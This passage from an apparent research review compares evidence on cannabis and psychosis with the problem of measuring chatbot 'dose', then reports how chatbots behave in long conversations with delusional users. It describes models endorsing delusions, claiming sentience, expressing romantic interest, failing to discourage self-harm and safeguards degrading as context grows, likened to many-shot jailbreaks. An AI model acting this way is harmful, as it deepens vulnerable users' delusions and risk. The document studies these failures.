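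Fergusson, Horwood and Ridder tried to remove the effect of such factors in *Tests of causal linkages between cannabis use and psychotic symptoms* (2005). They had followed 1,265 children in Christchurch, New Zealand, from birth, and 1,055 of them provided data on cannabis and psychotic symptoms at 18, 21 or 25. The researchers used a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each person's symptoms at times of heavier use with their symptoms at times of lighter use. A person has the same genes and childhood at 18 and at 25, so these cannot easily explain why the symptoms changed, but something that changes over time, such as losing a job, still could.

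The association remained. When Fergusson and colleagues then modelled both directions, they found that cannabis use increased symptoms but not the reverse. If anything, people with more symptoms used less, perhaps because some of them came to find cannabis unpleasant. Sami and Bhattacharyya (2018), in *Are cannabis-using and non-using patients different groups?*, cite evidence that people at high risk of psychosis often stop using cannabis because the symptoms distress them. If that is common, symptoms may affect cannabis use differently depending on age or experience. They could lead a 14-year-old to try the drug and a 22-year-old to give it up, which could reconcile the Dutch and New Zealand results.

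But the Christchurch study's measure of psychosis was weak. It consisted of ten items from a general symptom checklist, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that these overlap with personality traits such as suspiciousness. Degenhardt and colleagues add that some participants may have had the symptoms only while intoxicated.

More recent work has compared children's symptoms before and after they first used cannabis. If children use cannabis to self-medicate, their symptoms should rise before first use. If a shared vulnerability leads to both cannabis use and symptoms, future users should have more symptoms all along. If cannabis does harm, symptoms should rise faster after first use. Researchers who followed American children from about age 10 to 15 found signs of shared risk factors and of self-medication, according to PsyPost. Few 15-year-olds have used cannabis heavily for long, and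 most first episodes of psychosis come later, so the study has little bearing on what years of daily use might do.

The evidence that cannabis has an effect is stronger in people who already have a psychotic illness. Sami and Bhattacharyya describe a study that compared periods when patients used cannabis with periods when the same patients did not. Patients relapsed more often when they used it, and the risk was higher with more regular use. The association held after the researchers adjusted for other drug use and for whether patients took their medication. Changes in cannabis use predicted later relapses, but relapses did not predict later changes in use. Cannabis may therefore worsen an existing psychosis even if its role in first episodes is small.

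### Comparing relatives

Full brothers and sisters share half of their genes on average and usually grow up in the same home. If only one of them uses cannabis heavily and only that one becomes ill, their parents' income or mental illness is unlikely to explain the difference. Giordano, Ohlsson and colleagues (2015), in *The association between cannabis abuse and subsequent schizophrenia*, applied this idea to data from Swedish national registers. They identified 5,456 people under 50 who were first diagnosed with schizophrenia between 2000 and 2010, and matched each of them with five people of the same age, gender and country of birth. They counted someone as a cannabis abuser if that person had a medical record of cannabis abuse or a criminal conviction for it before the diagnosis.

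By that definition, 10.3% of the patients and 1.2% of the others had abused cannabis, an odds ratio of 10.44. The researchers then compared pairs of relatives in which only one had a record of cannabis abuse. They also repeated each comparison with a minimum gap between the cannabis record and the diagnosis, to exclude people who already had early symptoms when their cannabis abuse was recorded. The table gives the odds ratios for schizophrenia.

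| Comparison | No minimum gap | 3-year gap | 7-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 10.44 | 7.69 | 4.24 |
| First cousins | 9.40 | 7.19 | 4.05 |
| Half-siblings, same father | 9.15 | 7.82 | 4.18 |
| Half-siblings, same mother | 6.00 | 4.70 | 2.58 |
| Full siblings | 5.07 | 3.71 | 1.98 |
| Identical twins (estimated) | 3.92 | 3.31 | 1.67 |

The odds ratios fall as the relatives become closer, which suggests that much of the association comes from family background. Half-siblings share about a quarter of their genes whether they have the same mother or the same father, but in Sweden those with the same mother are much more likely to have grown up together. Their odds ratios are lower than those of half-siblings with the same father, so upbringing seems to matter as well as genes.

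The estimate of 1.67 for identical twins needs caution because Sweden had fewer than five pairs in which only one twin had a record of cannabis abuse. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line to the results for the other relatives and extended it to people who share all their genes and their whole upbringing. The estimate could be wrong if the real trend isn't a straight line.

Giordano and colleagues also ran the analysis for other drugs, leaving out anyone with a record of cannabis abuse. The odds ratio for schizophrenia was 9.04 for opiate abuse and 12.74 for sedative abuse, although there is little evidence that either type of drug causes psychosis. In the estimates for identical twins, both associations disappeared, while those for cannabis and stimulants remained. The results for opiates and sedatives suggest that family background alone can produce an association about as strong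 as the raw one for cannabis.

The full-sibling figure of 1.98 could still be too high or too low. It could be too high because one sibling may have had an experience the other did not, such as an assault, that led to both cannabis use and psychosis. Comparisons within families can be more vulnerable to this problem than comparisons between strangers. Someone in a prodrome may also behave oddly enough to attract the police, who then find the cannabis. But many heavy cannabis users never appeared in the registers, so some siblings counted as unexposed probably used it too, which would hide part of a real effect. A seven-year gap also excludes people whom cannabis made ill within a few years, and the researchers could not say which gap gives the most accurate estimate.

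### Using genes in place of the drug

Mendelian randomisation relies on the fact that parents have two copies of almost every gene and pass on one of them more or less at random. Some genetic variants make people slightly more likely to use cannabis. People have these variants from conception, so psychosis cannot have caused them. If cannabis causes psychosis, carriers should develop psychosis slightly more often than other people.

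Researchers divide the variant's association with psychosis by its association with cannabis use, both expressed as logarithms of odds ratios. In an invented example, a variant raises the odds of using cannabis by 10% and the odds of schizophrenia by 2%. The ratio is ln(1.02) ÷ ln(1.10), or about 0.21. Doubling the odds of cannabis use would then multiply the odds of schizophrenia by 2^0.21, an increase of about 15%.

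This works only if the variant affects cannabis use, is unrelated to confounders such as childhood poverty, and affects psychosis only through cannabis use. The last condition is the most doubtful. A variant that makes people impulsive might lead some of them to use cannabis and also raise their risk of psychosis in another way, and the calculation would wrongly include that added risk in the effect of cannabis.

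Researchers can also run the method in reverse, using variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia to see whether carriers use more cannabis. Most carriers never develop schizophrenia, so this tests the effect of liability to the illness, not of the illness itself. According to Sideli and colleagues, several such studies found that liability to schizophrenia partly explains why people start using cannabis, and suggested that the influence runs in this direction rather than from cannabis to psychosis. *Bidirectional relationships between cannabis use, anxiety and depressive symptoms* instead summarises the research as evidence of influence in both directions.

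Genetic risk for schizophrenia explains little cannabis use, though. A polygenic score estimates a person's genetic risk by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Sami and Bhattacharyya report that the score for schizophrenia accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in cannabis use. In the European study by Di Forti's group, the score did not predict whether people started using cannabis, how often they used it or how strong their cannabis was. Daily users of high-potency cannabis still had 5.4 times the odds of psychosis after the researchers adjusted for the score. These scores capture only part of the inherited risk, however, so some genetic confounding remains after the adjustment.

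Genetic studies are also poorly suited to questions about dose. Hall points out that many of them record only whether people have used cannabis in their lifetime or in the past year, which dilutes any effect of daily use.

### Legalisation and national rates of psychosis

A change in the law can act as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. Canada legalised recreational cannabis in 2018, and many US states have also legalised it. If cannabis causes psychosis and legalisation increases heavy use, new cases of psychosis should increase.

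Any rise in psychosis after legalisation might be too small to notice. Sideli and colleagues cite figures in which 11.3% of people used cannabis daily in US states that had legalised it, compared with 7.4% where it was illegal. If legalisation caused this whole difference and daily use doubles the risk of psychosis, a population that would have 1,000 cases without any daily use would have 1,074 before legalisation and 1,113 after, a rise of less than 4%. Even if daily use multiplied the risk by 3.2, the rise would be only about 7%. A change in how doctors diagnose psychosis could easily hide a rise of this size or be mistaken for one. Legalisation may also not have caused the whole difference in use, since places with many users may be more willing to legalise.

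The same arithmetic weakens an older argument against a causal effect. Sami and Bhattacharyya report that cannabis became much stronger over several decades without the expected rise in psychotic disorders, which critics took as evidence that it does not cause them. Other researchers replied that deaths and illness from heart disease have fallen while obesity has increased, which does not mean that obesity is good for the heart. Better treatment outweighed its effect. Some other factor could similarly have offset the effect of stronger cannabis on psychosis, although nobody has identified one that clearly did.

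Hospital admissions of patients with both a psychotic disorder and a cannabis use disorder rose steadily in Portugal, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But such admissions will increase whenever more people use cannabis or doctors ask about it more often, even if the drug has no effect on psychosis. To detect harm, researchers would need to know whether the total number of new psychotic illnesses also rose, and whether it rose most among the people whose use increased.

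### What the two sides conclude

Hall cites a 2016 review by Charles Ksir and Carl Hart as an example of the view that the association is not causal. Proponents argue that early symptoms and shared risk factors can explain it. In many studies, regular cannabis users have roughly twice the risk of psychosis after adjustment, and a few risk factors of similar strength could produce an association of that size. *Psychotic experiences are linked to cannabis use in adolescents in the community* supports this view, attributing the link to common environmental risk factors, with bullying, poverty and maltreatment as possible examples. Tobacco is another possible explanation, because many cannabis users smoke it and people with schizophrenia smoke more than others. In one British cohort, adjusting for cigarettes greatly weakened the association between cannabis and psychotic experiences, but a later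 follow-up of that cohort did not support the tobacco explanation.

Hall believes that regular cannabis use is a "contributory cause", one of several factors that combine to bring on psychosis or make it start earlier. He relies on the combined evidence that cannabis use usually comes before the illness, that the risk is higher with heavier use, and that THC produces psychotic symptoms in experiments. He adds, as Hill did about smoking, that to explain the link, any shared risk factor would have to rise in step with both cannabis use and psychosis, though the severity of childhood abuse might do so.

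He considers self-medication the weaker of the two alternatives because patients with psychosis give much the same reasons for using cannabis as everyone else, such as enjoying it and wanting to do what their friends do. He also argues that self-medication is inconsistent with the finding that patients do worse if they keep using cannabis. This argument is less convincing, because people may take a drug to relieve their anxiety in the short term even if it worsens their paranoia over time.

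Part of the disagreement is about how much proof to require. Degenhardt and colleagues argued for counting cannabis as a cause of psychosis in the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much illness various risks cause. They reasoned that a causal effect was "more likely than not", and that few causes of non-communicable disease apart from smoking could be proved "beyond reasonable doubt". They thought it more likely that cannabis brings on psychosis in vulnerable people than that it does so in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Hall adds that people on both sides tend to interpret the evidence in line with their views on legalisation, although accepting a causal effect does not commit anyone to prohibition.

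Most of the evidence is consistent with influence in both directions and considerable shared vulnerability. Hasin and Walsh (2020), in *Cannabis Use, Cannabis Use Disorder, and Comorbid Psychiatric Illness*, report that studies of reverse causation either ruled it out or found it explained only part of the association. Hall cites a review of genetic research in which Gillespie and Kendler found evidence of shared genetic risk and of early symptoms leading to cannabis use, but still concluded that cannabis plays a small causal role.

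Giordano and colleagues estimated that family background accounts for about two thirds of the association they found in the general population. If that is roughly right, many estimates of the harm done by cannabis are too high. Di Forti's group, for example, attributed 12% of first episodes of psychosis across their European sites to high-potency cannabis, and 30% in London and 50% in Amsterdam. They calculated those percentages by assuming that the whole adjusted association is causal.

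## What is a "dose" of conversation, and how can it be measured?

Cannabis researchers have measured use in occasions, days and milligrams of THC, and people who rank high on one measure can rank lower on another. Chatbot use can be measured in even more ways. Researchers have to choose a measure before they can identify heavy users, and their choice can change what they find.

In most chatbots, a conversation is a thread that the user can leave and return to days later. A session is a run of messages with no gap longer than a chosen cut-off, such as 30 minutes, so one conversation can include several sessions. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* gives its length as about three quarters of a word. Context length is the amount of earlier conversation that the model receives when it writes its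 next reply.

The table applies the main measures to two invented users over one week. User A has a single conversation, from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. on Sunday. User B has six ten-minute daytime sessions every day, each a new conversation. Both send a message every two minutes, and each message and its reply add about 400 tokens. User A started using the chatbot this month, and User B started a year ago.

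| Measure | Definition | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total minutes | Time spent reading, writing or talking | 180 | 420 |
| Messages | Number of messages from the user | 90 | 210 |
| Tokens | Length of all messages and replies | 36,000 | 84,000 |
| Sessions per day | Sessions in the week divided by seven | 0.14 | 6 |
| Longest session | Minutes in the longest session | 180 | 10 |
| Greatest context length | Most tokens of earlier conversation behind any reply | About 36,000 | About 2,000 |
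| Days of use | Days with at least one message | 1 | 7 |
| Night-time share | Share of messages between 23:00 and 04:59 | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative months | Months with any use since the person started | 1 | 12 |

Ranking people by total minutes can identify different heavy users than ranking them by longest session. If the danger lies in long conversations that run through the night, counting total minutes could put the people most at risk in the light-use group. Many surveys cannot distinguish one long session from many brief queries. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), for example, had engineering students report their AI use on a five-point frequency scale.

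In a study of loneliness rather than psychosis, the result depended on how chatbot use was measured. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. People who reported longer sessions were slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but frequency of use had no significant correlation with loneliness.

Some measures need more careful definition than the table gives. The hours that count as night vary between studies. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, used 11 p.m. to 4:59 a.m., whereas the Safespace study grouped the hours from 10 p.m. to 9 a.m. together. Researchers also need the user's local time, because a log in Coordinated Universal Time will show a message sent from San Francisco at 4 p.m. in summer as 11 p.m.

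Context length depends on the conversation, not the session. If B returned to the same conversation all week, its context could reach 84,000 tokens even though B never spent more than ten minutes at a time on it. The true figure may be lower, because some products shorten old text before passing it to the model, or higher, because some add notes from earlier conversations. Users can also copy text from one conversation to another. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, describes a user who asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality and then pasted it into several conversations. Counting tokens separately for each conversation would not show that they were connected.

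### From timestamps to minutes

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who obtained them under European data protection law. The files contain the text of each message, when it was created and the name of the model. They do not show whether the user spent the time between two messages reading, typing or doing something else.

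The average conversation in these files had 6 turns, each consisting of a message and its reply, and lasted 16.6 hours. Six turns would normally take far less time, so the figure apparently includes idle time. A question on Monday and a follow-up on Friday would count as a four-day conversation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analyzed 36 undergraduates' histories and found that the average session lasted 13.2 minutes. Students may use ChatGPT differently from other people, but most of this 75-fold gap probably comes from how duration is defined.

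Researchers can remove idle time with an inactivity cut-off, which ends a session after a long enough gap. Suppose someone sends seven messages in an evening, at 20:00, 20:04, 20:10, 20:35, 20:38, 21:25 and 21:30. In the table, each session's length is the time from its first message to its last.

| Cut-off | Sessions | Longest session | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |
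| 30 minutes | 2 | 38 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

A short cut-off can end the session while the user is still writing a long message, and a long one can count a meal break as chatbot use. Timestamps alone cannot show whether the user was writing or away, so researchers should report results for several cut-offs. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, took a similar precaution when they compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 online workers with the times at which they were doing paid tasks. They left out tasks that lasted more than two hours, since the worker might have abandoned them, then repeated the analysis with limits of one and four hours, and with no limit.

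Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a different method. They describe a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which some participants typed to ChatGPT and others could speak to it. Spoken conversations are easy to time by adding up the audio clips, but typed ones have no clips. The researchers wanted one method for both, so they estimated the duration of each message from the time until the next one:

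- if the next message came within a minute, they counted the actual gap;
- otherwise, they counted 15 seconds.

With this rule, a user who leaves for dinner adds only 15 seconds, but so does a user who is thinking or typing slowly. If a reply appears 10 seconds after a message and the user answers 50 seconds later, the exchange counts as 60 seconds. If the user instead spends three minutes on a longer answer, the exchange counts as only 25 seconds. If each reply took 10 seconds, the rule would give a total of about three minutes for the seven messages in the table.

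Phang and colleagues compared their estimates with the true length of the audio and found that the rule was broadly accurate but tended to underestimate. They add that it can underestimate text conversations in particular, because people type long questions that they would break up in speech. The audio comparison cannot show how large the error is for text. That error could matter a great deal in research on psychosis, because someone who writes pages about a conspiracy may go several minutes between messages.

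Counting messages would have avoided this problem, but the same conversation contains more messages when it is spoken, because people often put several questions into one typed message and ask them one at a time aloud. The trial's full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), therefore uses minutes. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with a neutral voice and 6.16 with a more engaging voice. Some of the difference between text and voice could come from how the researchers estimated time.

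### What the logs leave out

A provider's log covers someone's use of the same account on every device, but not their use of other providers' chatbots. Of the 408 workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study of paid tasks, 76.5% used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those conversations. A person who splits a long night of chatbot use between two providers would look like a moderate user in both logs.

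Tracking software on a phone or computer can cover several chatbots but misses use on other devices. When the Pew Research Center (2025) tracked people's web browsing, it could not see their use of apps outside the browser and may have missed their work computers. According to *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children*, researchers can reconstruct sessions from timestamped event logs on Android phones, but Apple restricts access to such detail, so iPhone studies often rely on screenshots of Screen Time summaries. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* used a parental monitoring app that records what young people type into chatbots. Keystrokes don't include the chatbot's replies, so they reveal little about potency.

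People also delete conversations, and their exported histories normally leave those out. A patient who recovers from a delusion and deletes the embarrassing chats could then look like a light user. Donated logs can have other gaps. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) let users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with fictional characters, remove sensitive passages before sharing their histories. The 237 people who shared their histories had used chatbots for longer, and disclosed more about themselves to the chatbots, than those who did not.

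### Adding potency

A simple way to take account of content is to multiply the amount of each conversation by a rating of its potency and add up the results:

D = Σ mᵢsᵢ

Here mᵢ is the amount of chatbot use in conversation i, such as the number of minutes, and sᵢ is the conversation's potency. Potency ranges from 0, for replies that neither validate false beliefs nor seek a relationship, to 1, for replies that do so throughout. Milligrams of THC are calculated similarly.

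Suppose A's conversation has a potency of 0.8 and each of B's has a potency of 0.1. A's dose is 180 × 0.8 = 144 and B's is 420 × 0.1 = 42, so A becomes the heavier user despite spending less time with the chatbot. If a different rater gave A's conversation a potency of 0.2, A's dose would be 36 and B would again rank first.

The formula makes strong assumptions. It treats ten minutes at a potency of 0.8 as equivalent to 80 minutes at 0.1, and eight hours in one night as equivalent to eight hours over a month. A rating of 0.8 also need not mean twice the potency of 0.4, although a laboratory can measure whether one sample of cannabis contains twice as much THC as another. Validating false beliefs may lead to psychosis and seeking a relationship may lead to dependence, so researchers should rate them separately. They should also report the amount and the potency individually, since a high D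 could come from either.

Clinicians could rate a few hundred conversations, but a study of thousands of users would need a language model to rate most of the conversations and people to check a sample. Such models do better on some questions than on others. Sehgal and colleagues checked an OpenAI model's labels for 100 of the workers' tasks against one researcher's. Cohen's kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.88 for the type of answer ChatGPT had supplied but only 0.63 for whether it had given usable help.

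Potency is probably harder to judge. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm. Agreement on whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs was 73.5% (0.52 after correcting for chance), compared with 99.5% (0.92) for self-harm. A rater often cannot know whether a belief is false. For example, someone who believes their employer is monitoring them may be right. Raters must also recognise fiction, and Phang and colleagues instructed their model to ignore stories that users had asked for help writing. A model that rates its own replies, or those of a closely related model, may miss errors that it would also make. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to label conversations, some of which were with GPT-4o.

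If one suspicious message is enough to label a whole conversation, long conversations are also more likely to be labeled wrongly. Suppose the rater has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message. It will then flag about 10% of harmless conversations with 10 messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 87% of those with 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Long conversations would appear more harmful even if their messages were no different from those in short ones.

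Phang and colleagues describe a correction for this. In a conversation with N messages, of which f have flags, they calculate the chance that a random sample of K messages would include at least one flag:

1 − C(N − f, K) ÷ C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. A 200-message conversation with two flagged messages would score 1 without the correction and about 0.10 with it when K is 10. When the researchers applied the correction to their trial, heavier users still had more emotional conversations, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the rest.

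Researchers could also rate the product instead of each conversation, much as Di Forti and colleagues used typical THC levels. They could send the same test messages to each version of a model, score the replies, and apply that version's score to all conversations with it. A user's state of mind could not influence the score, but it would miss differences between conversations.

### How well do people remember their use?

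Many studies have no logs and rely on people's own reports of how much they use chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review from September 2026, found that research on teenagers consisted mainly of self-reports, case reports and surveys at a single point in time.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 studies that compared people's accounts of their digital media use, mostly on phones, with logs. The correlation between self-reported and logged use was only 0.38. In a separate comparison, only 3 of 49 self-reported averages came within 5% of the logged average, while 23 were too high and 23 too low.

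There is less evidence on chatbots. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study in which members of the public estimated how often they used AI, and their estimates correlated moderately with their browsing records. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 people's survey answers with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. Minutes per session were similar in both, but the histories contained far more one-line messages than the survey answers suggested, and people may forget quick exchanges. Voncken did not link the answers to the histories, so the thesis cannot show how accurately any one person remembered their use.

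Questionnaires on "problematic" or "intense" use measure dose even less well. In Parry and colleagues' analysis, scales of problematic use correlated with logged use at only 0.25. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, argues that frequent use is not dependence unless people have lost control of it or it harms their lives. The "Chatbot Intensity Scale" in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) includes pride in using chatbots and the number of chatbots a person feels at ease with. Someone could score high on both items without spending much time with chatbots.

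The effect of these errors depends on whether they are random. Random error usually makes risk appear to rise less steeply with use. If people's estimates equal their true use plus random error, the slope shrinks by a factor equal to the square of the correlation between estimated and true use. A correlation of 0.38 gives a factor of 0.38², or about 0.14. If each extra hour a day truly tripled the odds of psychosis, researchers would find an odds ratio of only about 3^0.14, or 1.17, per extra hour. Random error can also hide a threshold, because some of the heaviest users end up in the middle group and raise its apparent risk.

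Non-random error in reported use can make the risk gradient look steeper or flatter than it is. As in the cannabis interviews, patients who search their memories for a cause may overstate their use, which can make heavy use appear to raise the risk when it does not. Patients who are ashamed of their use may understate it, which could make heavy use look safer than it is. Heavy users may also underestimate their use while light users overestimate theirs. If people who use a chatbot for one hour a day report two hours, and people who use it for five report four, the same difference in risk is spread over two hours instead of four, so each additional hour appears to add twice as much risk as it does.

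Parry and colleagues could not determine which kind of error dominates. But they cite several studies in which the accuracy of people's reports depended on how much they used media, and one in which it was related to their well-being. The error in surveys of chatbot use may therefore not be random, in which case a larger sample would not remove it.

### Where the comparison with cannabis fails

Researchers can check a dose of THC against blood samples, but they have no comparable independent standard for checking minutes, messages or D. It is also unclear when exposure ends. A user may spend the day after a conversation rereading the replies or thinking about them, and message logs don't record either activity.

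Potency also depends on the user's words, as it did when Ms. A asked for magical realism. In Sehgal and colleagues' study of depression, ChatGPT agreed uncritically somewhat more often with people who had more depressive symptoms. The difference was no longer robust after the researchers adjusted for topic, model version and other factors, which suggests that it came largely from what these people discussed and when. This is weak evidence because the researchers had not validated their ratings of sycophancy, but people with delusions could also draw more agreement through what they discuss. Their illness would then raise D, so including potency in the dose can make reverse causation harder to rule out.

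Chatbots also change much faster than cannabis, since a company can replace a chatbot's model overnight. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the share of conversations in which users followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. Users' habits may have changed over the same period, so the new model may not explain the whole rise.

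Even the name of the model does not fully identify the product. In Phang and colleagues' trial, the engaging and neutral voices came from the same version of ChatGPT, and the researchers made them differ by adding a few sentences of instructions. A company can change such instructions at any time without telling users. An hour of use in 2024 may therefore be a different exposure from an hour in 2026, and researchers who combine several years of logs need to compare people who used the same product at the same time.

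## What changes inside a conversation as it gets longer?

A chatbot's hundredth reply may differ a good deal from its first, because the model generates each reply from the earlier messages as well as the latest one. If later replies are more likely to validate a false belief, one three-hour conversation is a stronger exposure than three separate one-hour conversations. A chatbot that flatters people or professes love may also keep them talking, so the length of a conversation may be partly a result of its content.

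### How earlier messages shape the next reply

A language model writes a reply by predicting one token at a time, based on everything in its context window (the text it can take in at once). In a chat, that text includes the user's earlier messages and the chatbot's own replies. Suppose a user suggests in the fifth message that odd coincidences prove the world is a simulation, and the chatbot replies as if this were true. By the fiftieth message, the window contains dozens of messages in which both sides treat the simulation as real. A reply that continues in the same way now fits the text better than one that questions the premise.

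Context windows have become much larger. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, while GPT-4o had one of 128,000. If a message and its reply take up 400 tokens, the window grew from about 10 exchanges to 320. A false premise from early in the evening would have dropped out of the original window within the hour, but it could remain in GPT-4o's all night.

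Research on jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get around a model's safety training, has found that the more examples of a forbidden behaviour someone puts into the context, the more likely the model is to reproduce it. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that people with delusions may wear down the safeguards in a similar way without meaning to. Developers have also often trained and tested safeguards on single messages, which gives little assurance about how a model will behave after several hundred.

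But when a user is unwell, a longer conversation contains more evidence of it. A remark about a strange reflection in the mirror is ambiguous on its own, but not after fifty others like it. A model could therefore become safer as a conversation gets longer, and researchers have found some that do.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI reported

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began giving inappropriate replies late in a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose. Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone, according to Morrin's *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026). The company temporarily capped the length of sessions.

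OpenAI made a similar admission in August 2025, after a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old user. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company as saying that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

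In October 2025 OpenAI published results from 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversations got longer, while the October version stayed steadier. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company announced further changes meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others, though these percentages don't show how many replies were still unsafe.

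### Some models get worse and others get better

In December 2025, Nicholls and colleagues tested how five models responded to delusions. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with GPT-5. The conversation progressed from philosophical speculation to the conviction that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers then gave each model a test message, preceded by none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. In some of these messages, Lee planned to stop his psychiatric medication or cut off his family. The models had no way to tell that another model had written the earlier replies. Human raters scored each new reply for risk and for safety, both from 0 to 3.

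GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116 turns. It denied being conscious when it had no history but called itself "an emergent mind" when it had the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier with more history. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its score did not change significantly with more.

By contrast, the safety scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant rose as the conversation history grew. The scores measured behaviors such as challenging the delusion and directing Lee to outside help.

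The results are limited because most test messages received only one reply and the raters knew how much history each model had received. The larger problem is that Lee's conversation became more delusional as it got longer, so either the number of turns or their content could have caused the changes. By the end, the chatbot had a name, claimed to be conscious and was helping him document the simulation. To separate the effects of length and content, researchers could compare this history with 116 turns of harmless conversation, or with a short conversation that was just as delusional.

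In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) found similarly large differences among 15 models. They sent each model the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month, from a stressed and sleepless man who gradually becomes psychotic. Four raters judged whether each reply treated his experiences as a possible sign of illness. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first did this on days 5 and 6, and were doing it consistently by day 10. GPT-4o first did it on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never did, and their replies became more emotionally supportive as the man got worse. His messages also grew more alarming, so GPT-4o may have been responding on day 22 to that day's message and not to the accumulated history.

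Treating the man as ill did not guarantee a good response. GPT-5.1 treated him as ill but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a break from day 3, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature. Morrin cautions that ending a conversation abruptly may do harm, since patients whose psychotherapy ends early tend to do worse.

### Replaying real conversations

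*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of invented ones. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. For each user message, the model under test received the conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers discarded the reply and moved on to the user's next message in the log, so the tested model's replies never affected the conversation.

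The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour. A high figure in the last column is good.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 19.8 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 17.7 |
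| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, compared with 47.7% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and models released later that year would need separate tests.

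GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better in the test. One reason is that the researchers picked stretches of conversation where the original chatbot had shown the behaviour, so a fresh attempt would usually look better. The original chatbot may also have had instructions from OpenAI and notes from earlier conversations, which the test left out. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test chatbots through the apps people use. Scores from the developer interface may therefore understate the harm the product can do.

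Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. They ran this test only on GPT-5.4, the best performer in the table. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to suicidal users with no added messages, and in 41.1% with 350.

Longer histories also contain more bad replies for a model to imitate. The researchers therefore adjusted for the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. After this adjustment, each additional 100 messages still increased delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6. Discouragement of harm fell by about 4 points. Sycophancy and active encouragement of harm did not change detectably.

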